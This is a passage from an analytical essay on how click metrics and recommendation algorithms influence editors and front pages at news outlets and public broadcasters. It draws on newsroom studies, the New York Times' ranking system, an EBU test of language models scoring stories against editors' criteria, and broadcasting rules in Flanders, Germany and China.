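The effect was much the same for political news as for entertainment, but it varied with the type of outlet. The risk was 46% lower for popular articles across the BBC, the *Guardian* and the *Telegraph*, but 10% higher at the two tabloids. Bright and Nicholls speculate that tabloid editors already choose what their readers want, so the figures make less difference to them. If so, metrics can change behaviour most at the outlets where editors are supposed to put importance first.

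Because the study measures popularity before removal, it mostly avoids the objection that articles become popular by staying up longer. Two other objections remain. Important news, such as a resignation or a bombing, draws readers, but editors would keep it up even without audience data. Stories near the top of the page also get more clicks and are probably further from removal than those near the bottom. The model adjusts for the outlet and for whether a story is entertainment, but not for its importance or position, so the 26% is probably too high as a measure of how editors respond to clicks.

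Zamith's own study covers only the most prominent positions, which are the closest equivalent to human-chosen slots. For two months in late 2014, he recorded the five most prominent stories and the five most viewed ones on the home pages of 14 American news organisations. At the median organisation, only about a third of the prominent stories ever made the most-viewed list, and 22% did so while still prominent. Editors can't have kept the other 78% in place because they were on that list.

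Eight organisations had enough overlap for further analysis. At seven of them, popular stories were 22% to 62% less likely than others to drop out of the top five positions in the next 15 minutes. But a story that climbed the most-viewed list usually stayed where it was on the page or slipped slightly. Editors seem to have kept popular stories in view without promoting them, perhaps because many readers had already seen them.

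Zamith's study comes close to testing whether editors run an important story at the top when few people click on it. In 2014, editors often gave top positions to stories that were not among the five most read. However, a story can miss the top five and still have plenty of readers, and Zamith did not judge how important the stories were. The public most-read list is also much cruder than the dashboards editors could consult.

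Editors can also respond to clicks by ordering more stories on the same subject. *News selection criteria in the digital age*, a six-month study of five national newspapers in the Netherlands, found that the storylines of the most-viewed articles were more likely to get further attention. Zamith reports that this held on three of the five newspapers' websites. Even a person who fills a slot independently may therefore be choosing from a supply of stories that past clicks helped to shape.

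### Journalists who see the numbers

Inventing the stories is one way to separate popularity from importance. In *Beaten by Chartbeat?*, Lamot and Van Aelst (2019) asked 136 political journalists in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, to imagine running their outlet's website and to rank five headlines. One headline varied in topic, either young people's job prospects (hard news) or a popular television show (soft news), and in whether the news was good or bad. Some journalists saw it with rising or falling traffic figures on a copy of Chartbeat, a widely used audience dashboard, while the rest saw no figures.

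The table gives the headline's average prominence, from 1 for the bottom of the page to 5 for the top.

| | Rising traffic | No figures | Falling traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All versions of the headline | 3.00 | 2.67 | 2.46 |
| Television show only | 2.52 | 1.64 | 1.38 |

Rising traffic moved the television story up by almost a full place. The traffic figures had little effect on the story about jobs. Veteran and newer journalists responded to the figures in much the same way.

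Lamot and Van Aelst conclude that audience data matter less than traditional news values, such as a preference for bad news. This clearly holds for the choice between hard and soft news, which had an effect size of 0.33, compared with 0.063 for the traffic figures. But whether the news was good or bad had an effect size of 0.067, nearly the same as the traffic figures.

The result for hard news is mildly reassuring for a slot meant for public affairs. But it rests on a single topic, and each of the 12 versions of the test had only about 11 journalists. Each journalist also made only one choice, with no manager watching and nothing to gain from clicks. Lamot and Van Aelst expect journalists with click targets to behave differently.

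Experiments that paid journalists for attracting attention support that expectation. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. In one by Berger, German journalists wrote more negative and more emotional headlines when they could earn money by attracting attention. In a matching test, such headlines drew more readers, who then learned less. In a field experiment with a Kenyan news outlet, Balbuzanov and colleagues found that paying writers per click led to less local news and more attention-grabbing political stories. The language of both headlines and articles also became less positive.

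The Kenyan result shows how counting topics can mislead. Paying for clicks increased some political coverage, which a crude audit might record as an improvement.

Clicks can even be a poor guide to what readers will pay for. Capozza and colleagues describe a study by Martin, Vasserman and Pfiffer of how readers decide whether to subscribe when they hit a paywall. Readers were very willing to pay for hard news on topics such as local politics and public health, and engagement data severely underestimated the demand for investigative journalism. An editor who concluded from the dashboard that nobody wants investigations would be wrong, and the mistake would hurt both the business and the public.

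### Inside the newsrooms

Whether editors learn such lessons depends on who looks at the figures and how they interpret them. In *Metrics at Work*, Christin (2020) compared web journalism in the United States and France. She spent more than 500 hours observing eight newsrooms in New York and Paris and conducted 101 interviews, mostly in the early 2010s.

At the New York site Christin focused on, editors based major decisions on metrics, while staff writers were fairly unconcerned about them. At its Paris counterpart, editors had mixed feelings about metrics, but writers fixated on their traffic. They saw it as both a commercial measure and a sign that their work resonated in public debate. Christin attributes the contrast to the two countries' different journalistic traditions. In an article for the LSE (2015), she wrote that metrics have at least three sets of meanings, depending on the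 setting and who uses them.

These differences matter because editors, not writers, usually fill prominent slots. In a newsroom like the one in New York, relaxed writers would not be evidence that the slot was independent. A sceptical editor in a newsroom like the one in Paris might choose carefully, but from stories that writers had produced to attract readers.

*The Traffic Factories* (Petre, 2015) studied the company Chartbeat and two of its customers, the blog network Gawker Media and *The New York Times*. It shows that metrics affect journalists through their emotions as well as through pay and status.

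Chartbeat's staff knew that journalists distrusted audience data, so they designed the dashboard to show deference to editors' judgement, make low traffic less discouraging and give newsrooms something to celebrate. One employee told Petre that what mattered was "the feeling that the number produces". A live display that makes each placement feel like a small win or loss gives editors constant practice at predicting clicks but no comparable practice at judging what citizens need to know.

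Pay and status add to the pressure. When Petre did her fieldwork, Gawker gave bonuses based on its sites' visitor numbers and had begun to rank individual writers publicly by traffic. A screen called the Big Board showed the most popular stories across the company. Petre found that such rankings can overshadow other ways of judging work, even where traffic isn't the only official criterion. Christin (2014) described many publications as creating traffic-based bonuses.

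Yet Gawker's writers and editors generally did not feel that the system limited their freedom. Some found the numbers comforting, as proof of their competence when strangers abused them online. Asking editors whether they feel free may therefore not reveal drift, since a person who has come to share the ranking's priorities has no reason to feel constrained by it.

Gawker also tried the reverse of a human-chosen slot. In an article for Nieman Lab, Petre recounts that an editor, A. J. Daulerio, assigned one writer at a time to spend the day chasing traffic. The writer could post almost anything likely to raise the traffic shown on Chartbeat's meter, except photo galleries, pornography and racist material. In principle, this leaves the writer's colleagues freer to ignore the meter.

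At *The New York Times*, the same dashboard had little visible influence. The paper restricted reporters' access to metrics, and if editors used them at all, they seemed to do so mainly to confirm decisions they had already made. This is the strongest counterexample in this fieldwork to the idea that a dashboard inevitably changes its users. But the evidence comes from 23 interviews, because Petre could not observe the newsroom, and the paper's culture was already changing.

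Journalists have become less hostile to metrics over time. Christin and Petre (2020), in *Making Peace with Metrics*, combine their fieldwork and describe five ways in which newsrooms made the numbers acceptable:

- They distinguished good metrics from bad ones, such as page views.
- They pointed to cases where excellent work had also drawn a large audience.
- They built measurement tools of their own.
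- They described traffic as democratic feedback from readers.
- They justified popular stories as a subsidy for serious ones.

These arguments have different consequences for a human-chosen slot. Editors who make the subsidy argument keep the two aims separate, because they admit that some stories run for the money and so have a reason to protect the others. Editors who call clicks democratic feedback merge the aims, and if they believe readers have voted for the celebrity divorce, they have no obvious reason to put the city budget above it. But editors who ignored their readers completely did not necessarily serve them well, and some of this acceptance of metrics may be sensible adjustment.

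Christin and Petre found that efforts at persuasion sometimes failed. When managers made the link between traffic and revenue too explicit, morale was low, staff resisted and, in extreme cases, the organisation collapsed. Editors may therefore resist an explicit traffic target more than a friendly dashboard that pushes them in the same direction.

None of this fieldwork can show how much the pages changed. Interviews are good evidence of routines, such as who opens the dashboard in the morning, and of the reasons people give for their choices, but weaker evidence of the choices themselves. Bright and Nicholls point out that editors may misremember what swayed them, and may play down a habit their profession disapproves of. In earlier interviews they cite, many editors denied that popularity was a major factor, yet popular stories stayed up longer on the pages Bright and Nicholls recorded.

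The two kinds of evidence are most convincing together. At the German news site in the slot 4 experiment, for example, the mix of subjects on the page matched what staff said about watching clicks.

### From public values to settings

Developers and data scientists now help shape pages at public broadcasters. *Public Service Media, Diversity and Algorithmic Recommendation* (Sørensen, 2019) draws on 25 interviews conducted between December 2016 and April 2019, centred on recommendation projects at nine European public broadcasters.

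At first, broadcasters' staff tended to see recommenders as black boxes and distrusted them. Over the two years, editors gained more control, and in this respect they adapted the recommenders to their own habits rather than the reverse. They could set business rules that limit or redirect what the algorithm shows in a given slot, tag programmes, and give some programmes priority in searches. In many systems, they could also override the result by hand.

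Most of the broadcasters had no clear official definition of diversity, so the staff who configured the system had to decide for themselves what it meant. Most interviewees thought a varied catalogue was enough, although any one viewer may still see only a narrow part of it. One broadcaster wrote a rule that after a viewer had watched two programmes of the same genre, the system would offer two other genres, so two dramas might lead to a documentary and the news. The interviewee who described the rule called it "simplistic", because changing the genre doesn't necessarily change the viewpoint.

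Politicians, editors and viewers mean different things by diversity. The lack of a formal definition was useful to editors because it let them avoid choosing openly between these meanings. Setting a parameter requires that choice, and until someone makes it, nobody can say at what point a page has drifted, even a page like the German streaming service's, where 69% of the editors' picks were entertainment.

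Sørensen (2020), in *The Datafication of Public Service Media Dreams, Dilemmas and Practical Problems*, followed this process at the Danish broadcaster DR through 16 interviews with five members of staff over almost four years. Early in 2017 Jakob Faarvang, who led the personalisation project, told him, "We are a house of editors." Faarvang said DR would lose its identity if the algorithm drove what viewers saw. By 2020 he said the algorithm could make DR more relevant to its users while still fulfilling the editors' intentions.

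In September 2020 DRTV's front page still had only one fully personalised row, which only logged-in users saw. The specialist who configured the system expected editors to keep the top rows for a long time, but said DR could personalise more rows once the results were as precise and interesting as the editors' own. This is a reasonable standard for recommendations, but it doesn't ensure that DR meets its remit, because a row can be precise and interesting without containing anything DR has a duty to promote.

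The meaning of diversity also shifted when DR tried to put it into practice. The system could find groups of viewers with similar habits and offer each group programmes that a neighbouring group liked. Faarvang said that the aim was not necessarily to lead a viewer from pop music to the news. An algorithm can do this with viewing data alone, and it may well widen people's tastes. But it selects programmes based on what slightly different viewers already enjoy, rather than what citizens should come across. Faarvang said that breadth was hard to define because it could refer to programmes, genres or themes.

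The effect of a rule that promotes programmes about democracy also depends on whether someone labelled those programmes correctly months earlier. DR assigned each programme a category when commissioning it, and practical obstacles and a strong tradition made the category hard to change. If a programme changed during production, its label could therefore hide what viewers would value in it. Sørensen heard at other broadcasters that editorial assistants often copied one episode's description to the next.

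*Inform, educate, entertain... and recommend?* (2022), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, found the same weakness at the BBC and other broadcasters. It drew on interviews with 11 BBC staff from editorial, product and engineering teams, and with representatives of six other European public broadcasters. Interviewees consistently named poor, inconsistent labels as a barrier, especially to systems that try to offer variety instead of maximising engagement. Clicks are recorded automatically in a standard form, but staff have to spend time describing a programme's public value. A broadcaster short of money will therefore tend to have better data on engagement than on its remit, regardless of its editors' priorities.

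Broadcasters' values led them to set different objectives from those of commercial services. According to the institute, they wanted to reach more varied audiences rather than maximise engagement, and to be useful to everyone rather than maximise time spent. Usefulness to society is much harder to measure than reach. The institute recommends that public broadcasters first define their value for the digital age and then bring editors and developers into the same teams from the start.

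In the interviews, BBC staff and their counterparts abroad also agreed to a striking degree that audiences want and expect personalisation, but the institute found little public evidence for this. Interviews are well suited to finding a belief that shapes designs, but checking whether it is true requires another method.

Newer interviews, such as those for *Not That Personal* (2026), suggest that public broadcasters still see themselves as editorial organisations. These statements are evidence of what the broadcasters intend, but an organisation can sincerely hold to its intentions while its page changes.

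Guarding against drift would need someone in authority to notice it. At the broadcasters in Sørensen's 2019 study, development teams mostly used their performance measures internally, to compare algorithms. Senior managers had shown little interest in these measures and paid much more attention to broadcast television figures. Many editors and journalists had dashboards showing how their content performed online. The people choosing the programmes could therefore see what was popular, but measures of diversity, where teams had managed to define them, were rarely shared outside the technical department.

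## Hybrid designs in use and the rules that protect them

Editors and data scientists at The New York Times have built editorial judgement into the home page's ranking software and given editors tools to inspect the results. Nieman Lab republished the fullest description of the system, an October 2024 article by Zhen Yang, a data scientist at the Times. The Times publishes more than 250 stories a day, and its home page has room for 50 to 60 at a time. By October 2024, algorithms helped to fill nearly half of the page.

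Algorithms run separate modules, or blocks of stories. The first of these modules were low on the page. Since spring 2024, an algorithm has also run the features module, at the top right of the web version. When there is major news, editors can add an algorithmic module of further coverage to complement the main stories.

### How the Times fills a module

Editors first pool the eligible stories, either by picking them by hand or by setting rules for a query that collects them. Editors select the pool for the "In Case You Missed It" module, below the opinion section, according to Digiday's *How publishers are experimenting with more homepage personalization sections*.

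The second step is ranking, usually with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns by trying alternatives and can use a reader's history or location. According to AI Loves Data's talk *Algorithmic Recommendations at The New York Times*, the Times retrains its model every 15 minutes on how people respond, and a setting controls how often the model tries unfamiliar stories.

On its own, the bandit would rank stories by how likely people are to click on them. The Times can combine the bandit's estimates with a score for editorial importance. The score comes either from editors, who rank the stories in the pool, or from software, which infers that a story is more important the longer it stayed in prominent positions on the home page.

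The inferred score saves editors work, but it may indirectly reintroduce engagement. Bright and Nicholls found that editors on several British news sites left popular stories up for longer. If Times editors do the same, their past decisions partly reflect clicks. Any prominent positions that an algorithm filled would add to this effect. Asking editors to rank the pool avoids the algorithm's influence, but clicks may still influence the editors.

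The third step, finishing, applies rules to the ranked list. Editors can pin a story to the top of a module, where every reader sees it until an editor unpins it. Because pinning is blunt, the team also built "exposure boosting". A boosted story starts at the top and moves down at a rate editors set in advance, until the bandit takes over. The Times also sets a minimum exposure for stories in a module.

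Other rules push down stories that a reader has already read, or has seen several times without clicking. The software counts several sightings within a short period as one, so that the page doesn't change too fast for frequent visitors. It also replaces old recommendations for people who rarely visit. Editors choose these time limits using their own judgement and A/B tests.

The rule treats an ignored story as an unwanted one. Some readers of Yahoo! Japan's front page learned from headlines they never clicked on, so replacing those stories would do them little harm. But if readers pass over a budget story because it looks dull, the rule removes it after showing it a few times, when an editor might have wanted to keep it up. Pinning the story can prevent this, but only by showing it to everyone.

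The filters also confused the newsroom. Reporters had usually read their own stories, so the home page hid those stories from them, and they couldn't tell whether other people saw them. The team built a browser extension that shows editors every algorithmic module, the stories eligible for it and the versions being tested. Another tool alerts editors when the pool or a headline changes. Few of the public broadcasters' editors in earlier interviews had comparable tools. But the Times also gives its editors a nearly live dashboard of how the algorithm's stories perform, so better oversight comes with more exposure to engagement data.

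After the change to the features module, editors made a third fewer daily updates to it, and engagement rose. The Times hasn't reported what happened to the mix of subjects. It planned to test reordering whole modules by a combination of editorial importance, engagement and personalisation. A module of hand-picked stories could then move down the page while keeping all its slots. The Times doesn't seem to have published a newer figure than "nearly half", so the current share is unclear.

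### Who sets the exposure minimum

Exposure minimums were a response to editors' fear that less popular stories would disappear. According to Nieman Lab, the guarantee made it possible to introduce algorithms in prominent parts of the page. In effect, editors gave up control of some positions in return for a guaranteed minimum number of impressions.

A higher minimum gives weak stories more exposure but usually lowers total engagement, so the Times sets the level through discussion with the newsroom and A/B tests. The weak point of this design is that the tests measure engagement, whose influence on the feed the minimum is meant to limit. Suppose a test finds that raising the minimum from 10,000 impressions to 20,000 reduces clicks by 0.4%. Anyone who wants to lower the minimum can repeat the test next year and cite the loss, while its defenders have to argue for it without a comparable figure.

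Part of any minimum would exist without editors, because a bandit algorithm needs some impressions to estimate a story's click rate. If the true rate is 2%, a thousand impressions will produce about 20 clicks, give or take four or five, which is enough to distinguish the story from one with a rate of 5%. A minimum protects a story only if it exceeds what the algorithm needs for learning. If the Times tuned its minimum purely for engagement, it would probably end up near that level.

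A fixed minimum also covers a smaller share of impressions as the audience grows. If a module gets 5 million impressions a day and 25 stories each have a minimum of 20,000, the minimums cover 10% of the total. If traffic doubles and nobody changes the setting, they cover 5%.

One reply is that editors share the decision. With a test, they can see how much engagement the protection loses and decide to accept that loss. Without one, managers might imagine a much larger loss and refuse. This is a good reply if the editors in the discussion are free to accept lower engagement. The New York Times' job advert *Temporary Staff Editor, Home Team* describes the home page team as "at the heart of engagement efforts in the newsroom", though it also asks editors to check the quality and tone of what the paper publishes. Job adverts are weak evidence of how anyone behaves, but the people who negotiate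 the minimum may also have to answer for the clicks it loses.

The Times could reduce the conflict by letting editors set the minimum on editorial grounds and using tests only to find how to deliver it with the least loss, for instance by choosing the time of day.

Published research offers little help with such choices. When Higley and colleagues built their newsletter, they reviewed research on multiple objectives, page layout and editorial values, but found few methods they could apply to a page with a curated "Top News" section above a personalised one. They also hesitated to divide the newsletter into sections because the standard accuracy tests assume a single ranked list. Teams that rely on such tests for convenience can therefore be discouraged from using human-chosen slots before they have any click data.

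### A language model that applies editors' criteria

Editors have time to read a limited number of stories, which limits both the slots they can fill and the pools they can put together by hand. The European Broadcasting Union has tried using language models to apply editors' criteria instead. *Public Service Algorithm* (Mel and Noir, 2025) describes a test of this on A European Perspective, a news exchange between public broadcasters that takes in about 2,000 stories a day.

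A committee made up mostly of senior editors developed four criteria:

- in-depth analysis: expert analysis of important issues, based on facts
- diversity: stories about under-reported communities that add new voices
- cross-border relevance: stories that matter to a wider European audience
- forward-looking: stories about constructive approaches to widely shared problems

The project invited 30 editors to rate 30 randomly chosen articles on each criterion, and 27 took part. Eight language models rated the same articles in English translation. The editors and models used checklists worth up to five points. For in-depth analysis, an article earned one point each for verifiable facts, essential details, an expert voice, at least two named sources and broader insights.

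Mel and Noir measured how reliably the editors' average rating distinguished between articles, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was 0.94 for in-depth analysis, 0.89 for cross-border relevance, 0.79 for diversity and 0.75 for forward-looking stories. These figures describe the panel's average, and individual editors agreed much less. If R is the reliability of an average over k editors, the reliability of one editor's rating is

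R / (k − (k − 1)R)

If each average came from 15 editors, for example, a single editor's reliability would be about 0.52 for in-depth analysis and only 0.16 for forward-looking stories. This strengthens the case for the method, because an editor working alone at night may be a poor guide to what the newsroom values, and a model that matched the panel's average could be a better one.

The two best models, Qwen 72B and Mistral Nemo, each had four of the panel's top five articles in their own top five. The other six models had two or three. Five articles chosen at random from the 30 would include fewer than one of the panel's top five on average, so the models did clearly better than chance. Newer models would probably do better than these, most of which date from 2024.

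The evidence is still slight. The paper reports 75% agreement for the best models, which is impossible with five articles, and its lists show 80%. It also reports more than 4,000 editor ratings, although 30 editors rating 30 articles on four criteria could give at most 3,600. Picking the best of eight models on the same 30 articles also inflates the winner's score.

The criteria suit a European exchange of background stories better than a front page, because none of them measures how important an event is. A short agency report that a government has fallen could score badly on all four. The diversity checklist gives separate points for focusing on an ethnic or linguistic minority, on a disadvantaged age group or disability, and on gender or sexuality, so a thorough report about the Roma would get three points out of five unless it also covered another group.

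### Optimising against a model of editors

A model like this is outside the feedback loop at first, because its scores don't depend on clicks. It can also assess every story, whereas a human-chosen slot protects only what is in it. But the score is a proxy for editors' judgement, and it becomes less trustworthy when a ranking algorithm searches for the stories that score highest.

Suppose one story in 500 has a quirk that makes the model wildly overrate it. A test on 30 stories would have a 94% chance of including no such story, so the model could pass. A day's intake of 2,000 would include about four, and those could take four of the top five places on the page.

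Writers can adapt to the checklist as well. Once they know that a second named source earns a point, they will add one, which may improve the article. They may also add a token quotation from a member of a minority, which probably won't. A human editor can be fooled too, but one who notices the trick can immediately start ignoring it, while under the checklist it keeps earning points until someone rewrites the rules.

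Mel and Noir intend editors to use the score as a threshold when they select stories. Selection then depends less on the exact score than it would under ranking, because a story gains nothing from scoring far above the threshold and people still make the final choice. They also plan to study how readers respond to highly rated stories and to explore thresholds for recommendation systems. Reader data could show that a criterion is useless. But if they then adjusted the criteria until the chosen stories got more clicks, the model would become another engagement predictor.

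Updating the model on editors' recent choices doesn't keep it independent either, because those editors may have been following their dashboards. Freezing the model avoids that problem, but its scores will become outdated as different issues become important. It would be safer for editors to regularly rate a fresh sample of stories without seeing the model's scores. The sample would include the stories the model ranks highest, because errors there do the most damage. The model would still serve as an anchor, but only because people outside the loop keep correcting it.

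### VRT's contracts with the Flemish government

A newsroom can abandon any of these designs when revenue falls. VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster, has made part of the commitment in a contract with the government. The contract sets the terms for a basic grant of about €296 million a year, according to the Vlaamse Regering's *Beheersovereenkomst VRT 2026-2030*, a note by the media minister.

VRT's contract for 2021 to 2025 required it to broaden people's tastes through algorithms and curation, and to measure the effect continuously. The Flemish media regulator, the Vlaamse Regulator voor de Media, checks each year whether VRT has met its targets, and judged this one met in its *Toezichtsrapport VRT 2025* (2026). The evidence was a "taste score" for users of the streaming service VRT MAX, which averaged 29.8 in December 2025, up from 28.8 in 2024.

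The one-point rise in the taste score is hard to interpret. The regulator's report gives neither a formula for the score nor a minimum value, so it isn't clear what result would have counted as failure. VRT did have a clear target for active users, half of those registered, and missed it with 47.9%. The taste score may also have risen for reasons unrelated to the algorithms, such as a change in the programmes on offer.

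The score was VRT's own figure. The regulator checked some of VRT's data against radio playlists and television schedules from two months, but only the data on culture items in the television news and on Flemish and Dutch-language music. The regulator, the Vlaamse Regulator voor de Media, complains in its *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) that its resources have not grown in step with its tasks. Auditing a recommendation system would take much more work than checking playlists and schedules.

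According to the compliance report, the bandit for VRT's top banner takes account of the user's device and the time of day, and chooses from a selection made by VRT's curation team. Editors therefore still control what can appear there. VRT has also automated much of its newsletters, using algorithms that its editors helped to design. The daily sports newsletter, for example, systematically includes sports other than football and cycling.

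The contract for 2026 to 2030 is firmer in some places and looser in others. The text sent to the Flemish government in 2025 commits VRT to avoiding filter bubbles and to using "algotorials", a blend of algorithms and editorial choice, to guide people towards varied media use. Elsewhere, it provides only that taste-broadening algorithms "can" have a place on VRT's platforms. A person must always have final responsibility for what VRT offers, but someone can be responsible for a system without choosing any of the items it shows.

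VRT no longer has a separate target for broadening taste. The nearest replacement is a target to increase the number of active VRT MAX users who watch or listen to at least three genres. This is easier to understand than a taste score and, unlike a guarantee of positions, concerns what people choose. But it measures the number of these users rather than their share. If VRT MAX grew from 1 million active users to 1.2 million while the proportion using three genres fell from 40% to 35%, the number would rise from 400,000 to 420,000 and VRT would meet the target. A viewer could also qualify by watching a crime series, a comedy and a quiz show, depending on how VRT defines genres.

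The regulator and VRT decide together how to measure the targets. The regulator may rely on VRT's own reports or do its own checks, and the Court of Audit can examine the data and the methods. Several other targets apply to the catalogue, such as a minimum of 15% documentaries among the videos. VRT could meet that minimum and still put the documentaries where few viewers will see them. The contract requires VRT MAX to give Flemish programmes a prominent place, but it doesn't define prominence.

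When the parties signed the contract, opposition politician Gwendolyn Rutten complained that it "excels mainly in vagueness and procrastination", according to Belga News Agency's *Flemish government and broadcaster VRT sign five-year management agreement*. Her criticism seems fair for the clauses on algorithms. VRT must also save €16 million by 2030, which may make automated curation more attractive.

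### The German media treaty

A media treaty between Germany's sixteen states governs the country's public broadcasters. Since a 2023 amendment, it has included a clause on their recommendation systems, which should allow people to form opinions openly and support a broad public debate. The clause doesn't specify what share of recommendations editors should choose or set a numerical target for diversity. ZDF, one of the broadcasters, has tried to quantify such duties with four measures for its recommendations.

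A clause about recommendation systems can also miss part of the problem. In the German streaming data from 2022, editors' picks contained more entertainment than the algorithm's. The broadcasters' general remit covers both sets of picks, but the clause about recommendation systems wouldn't change what the editors choose.

Evidence of compliance is scarce. The review of ZDF's online services that its television council opened in March 2026 is one chance to collect some, because the first step is to assess whether the services meet society's democratic, social and cultural needs. In a joint submission, the digital policy association D64 and other civil society groups asked for user profiles that work across broadcasters, to improve personalisation while collecting little data. They also wanted the broadcasters to commit to common programme labels, which would make it easier to check the variety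 of recommendations, but they didn't ask ZDF to publish such a check.

### China's rule for prominent pages

China regulates prominent positions much more directly. Its rules on algorithmic recommendation, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with three other agencies, took effect in March 2022. Article 11 requires platforms to set up mechanisms for manual intervention and user choice, and to actively present information that fits "mainstream" values in places such as home pages, trending searches, topic lists and pop-up windows.

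Technically, this resembles the designs above. People can override the ranking, and content with an approved purpose gets the best positions even if something else would attract more clicks. A platform that followed the rule closely might drift very little from its stated goal. But the state defines the mainstream, so the rule can be used to place praise of officials above criticism of them, as well as news above celebrity gossip. Human control of this kind holds a feed to whatever goal its owner or government has chosen, so evidence that it prevents drift doesn't show that the public benefits.

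Democratic governments also choose goals. VRT's contract includes targets for programmes about Flemish history and identity, which reflect the governing parties' priorities. The difference is how the government sets the goals and how much they dictate. According to the Vlaamse Regering, before the contract the Flemish parliament held hearings with a wide range of groups and passed a resolution, and an advisory council gave its opinion. The contract also guarantees VRT's editorial autonomy. People who dislike the goals can criticise them in public and vote for other parties.

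### Comparing the safeguards

The table compares the designs and rules on what they guarantee, who can change them, which measure judges them and who can check them.

| Safeguard | Guarantee | Who can change it | Measure | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned story at the Times | Top place in a module for all readers | Editors, at any time | Editors' judgement | Editors; readers can see the story but not the pin |
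| Exposure minimum at the Times | A number of impressions per story | Editors and the algorithm team | A/B tests of engagement, with editors' judgement | Staff with access to the data |
| Public Service Algorithm | A score on four criteria, but no position | The project's editors and engineers | Agreement with a panel of editors | Anyone, for the published test data and instructions |
| VRT's contract for 2026 to 2030 | Efforts towards varied media use and a prominent place for Flemish programmes, but no fixed share of positions | The government and VRT, by agreement | Number of users who choose three genres | The regulator and the Court of Audit |
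| German media treaty | Recommendations that support broad debate | The sixteen states | No fixed measure | The broadcasters' supervisory councils |
| Article 11 in China | Prominent places for "mainstream" content | The state agencies | Officials' judgement | Officials |

Pinning fixes a story's position most firmly, but one editor can remove the pin in a moment. The Flemish and German rules are much harder to change, but neither reserves a fixed position or share of the page. This is sensible, because a law that named the stories for the top of the page would take the choice away from editors, as the Chinese rule partly does.

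A contract could instead require that items editors pick individually receive at least a fifth of the impressions on a broadcaster's start page, and leave the choice of items to the editors. The regulator could check the share from the broadcaster's logs, and the broadcaster could not lower it even if an A/B test showed that the editors' picks lost clicks. Editors could still fill their fifth with crime series, so the broadcaster would also need to publish what they chose.
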